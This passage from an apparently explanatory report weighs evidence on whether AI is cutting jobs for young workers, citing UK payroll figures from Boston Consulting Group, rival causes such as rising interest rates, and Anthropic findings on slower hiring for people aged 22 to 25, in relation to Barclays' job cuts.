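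This is good evidence against mass replacement in the United States by that autumn, but weak evidence about particular groups, because a fall in jobs for junior developers could easily be too small to notice in a national total. Benefit claims also provide little information about people whom employers never hired.

Boston Consulting Group looked at the number of young people in payroll jobs in Britain. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, that number fell by 10% in finance, or about 3.5% a year, and by 30% in information and communication, or about 11% a year. The latter sector includes software companies. Payroll figures count the people employers pay, so they don't depend on what companies say about AI.

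The figures don't show what caused the losses either, and Raoul Ruparel of Boston Consulting Group urged caution about causes. AI is an obvious possibility because the period begins just as ChatGPT appeared, but British interest rates were also rising steeply then, and technology companies were about to reverse much of their pandemic hiring. That reversal or AI coding tools could explain why information and communication lost more young workers than finance did. The figures also end before Barclays began its 2026 cuts and cover only young people, while the bank has not published the ages of those leaving.

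Comparing occupations within the same economy gives better evidence of whether AI is the cause. If AI is reducing employment, young people should be doing worse in jobs where it can do many of the tasks than in jobs where it can't. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found tentative evidence of this for people aged 22 to 25, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). The effect was slower hiring, which neither Challenger's AI total nor Layoffs.fyi would include because no one is laid off. 中财网 also mentions unnamed studies that found AI has not caused mass unemployment but has affected people early in their careers more than others.

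If the same thing is happening at Barclays, the 5,000 figure won't capture all of AI's effect on jobs there, because it leaves out graduate and developer posts that the bank would otherwise have created.
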